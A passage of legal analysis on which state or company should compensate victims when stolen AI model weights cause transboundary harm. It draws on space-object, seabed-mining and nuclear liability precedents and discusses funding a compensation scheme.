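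The result is encouraging for State D because a great power paid, but it paid only half of a claim that a treaty clearly supported. Canada also relied on general principles of law, but the Soviet Union never conceded that those principles required it to pay. A satellite launch normally involves a government decision, whereas State A may have had no part in the company's decision to train a model.

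Walton's *Duties Owed* (2017) proposes extending liability for transboundary harm to low-intensity, state-sponsored cyberattacks. Her main example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea and which cost the company at least $15 million. Walton found it hard to identify a rule of international law that the attack had broken. Under her approach, liability arises from the harm itself, if it is serious enough and the activity caused it. The causal link need not be physical, so a claimant could avoid the problem that software creates under the Prevention Articles.

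Walton's proposal suits a claim against State C, which chose to attack, but it was not written for governments whose companies lose dangerous software. If State D extended the idea to State A, every government would in effect insure the world against thefts from its companies, however well it supervised them. The 2011 seabed opinion weighs against that extension because, as Pemmaraju explains, a sponsoring state that has done its duty owes nothing for damage its contractor causes, even if the contractor can't pay. The chamber suggested a trust fund for losses that no one else was liable to cover.

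Tran looks to the nuclear industry for ways to compensate victims of AI harm across borders. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, the operator must pay even if nobody proves it was at fault. At least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member states together. If stolen weights caused a loss of €1 billion under a similar scheme, the company's insurer would pay the first €700 million and the company's government would pay the other €300 million.

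The nuclear model is especially relevant to theft. Tran notes that no nuclear liability convention excuses the operator after a terrorist attack, though the Paris Convention excludes damage from armed conflict or insurrection. The 1963 Vienna Convention expressly covers stolen nuclear material and allows claims for up to 20 years after the theft. A liability scheme for model weights could set a much shorter period, because within a year or two a stolen model may be no more dangerous than one that is freely available.

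Tran considers it very difficult to decide which company should pay for AI harm, since many firms may adapt and use the same model. This is easier in cases of theft, because the developer had the weights and lost them. Deciding who would pay into the fund is harder. Countries without frontier developers may refuse to cover other countries' mistakes, while public money could protect developers' profits and weaken their reasons to be careful. A fund could reduce the second problem by charging companies more if their models are more dangerous or badly guarded. Tran doesn't propose a particular institution, and expects rivalry between the United States and China to make any agreement difficult.
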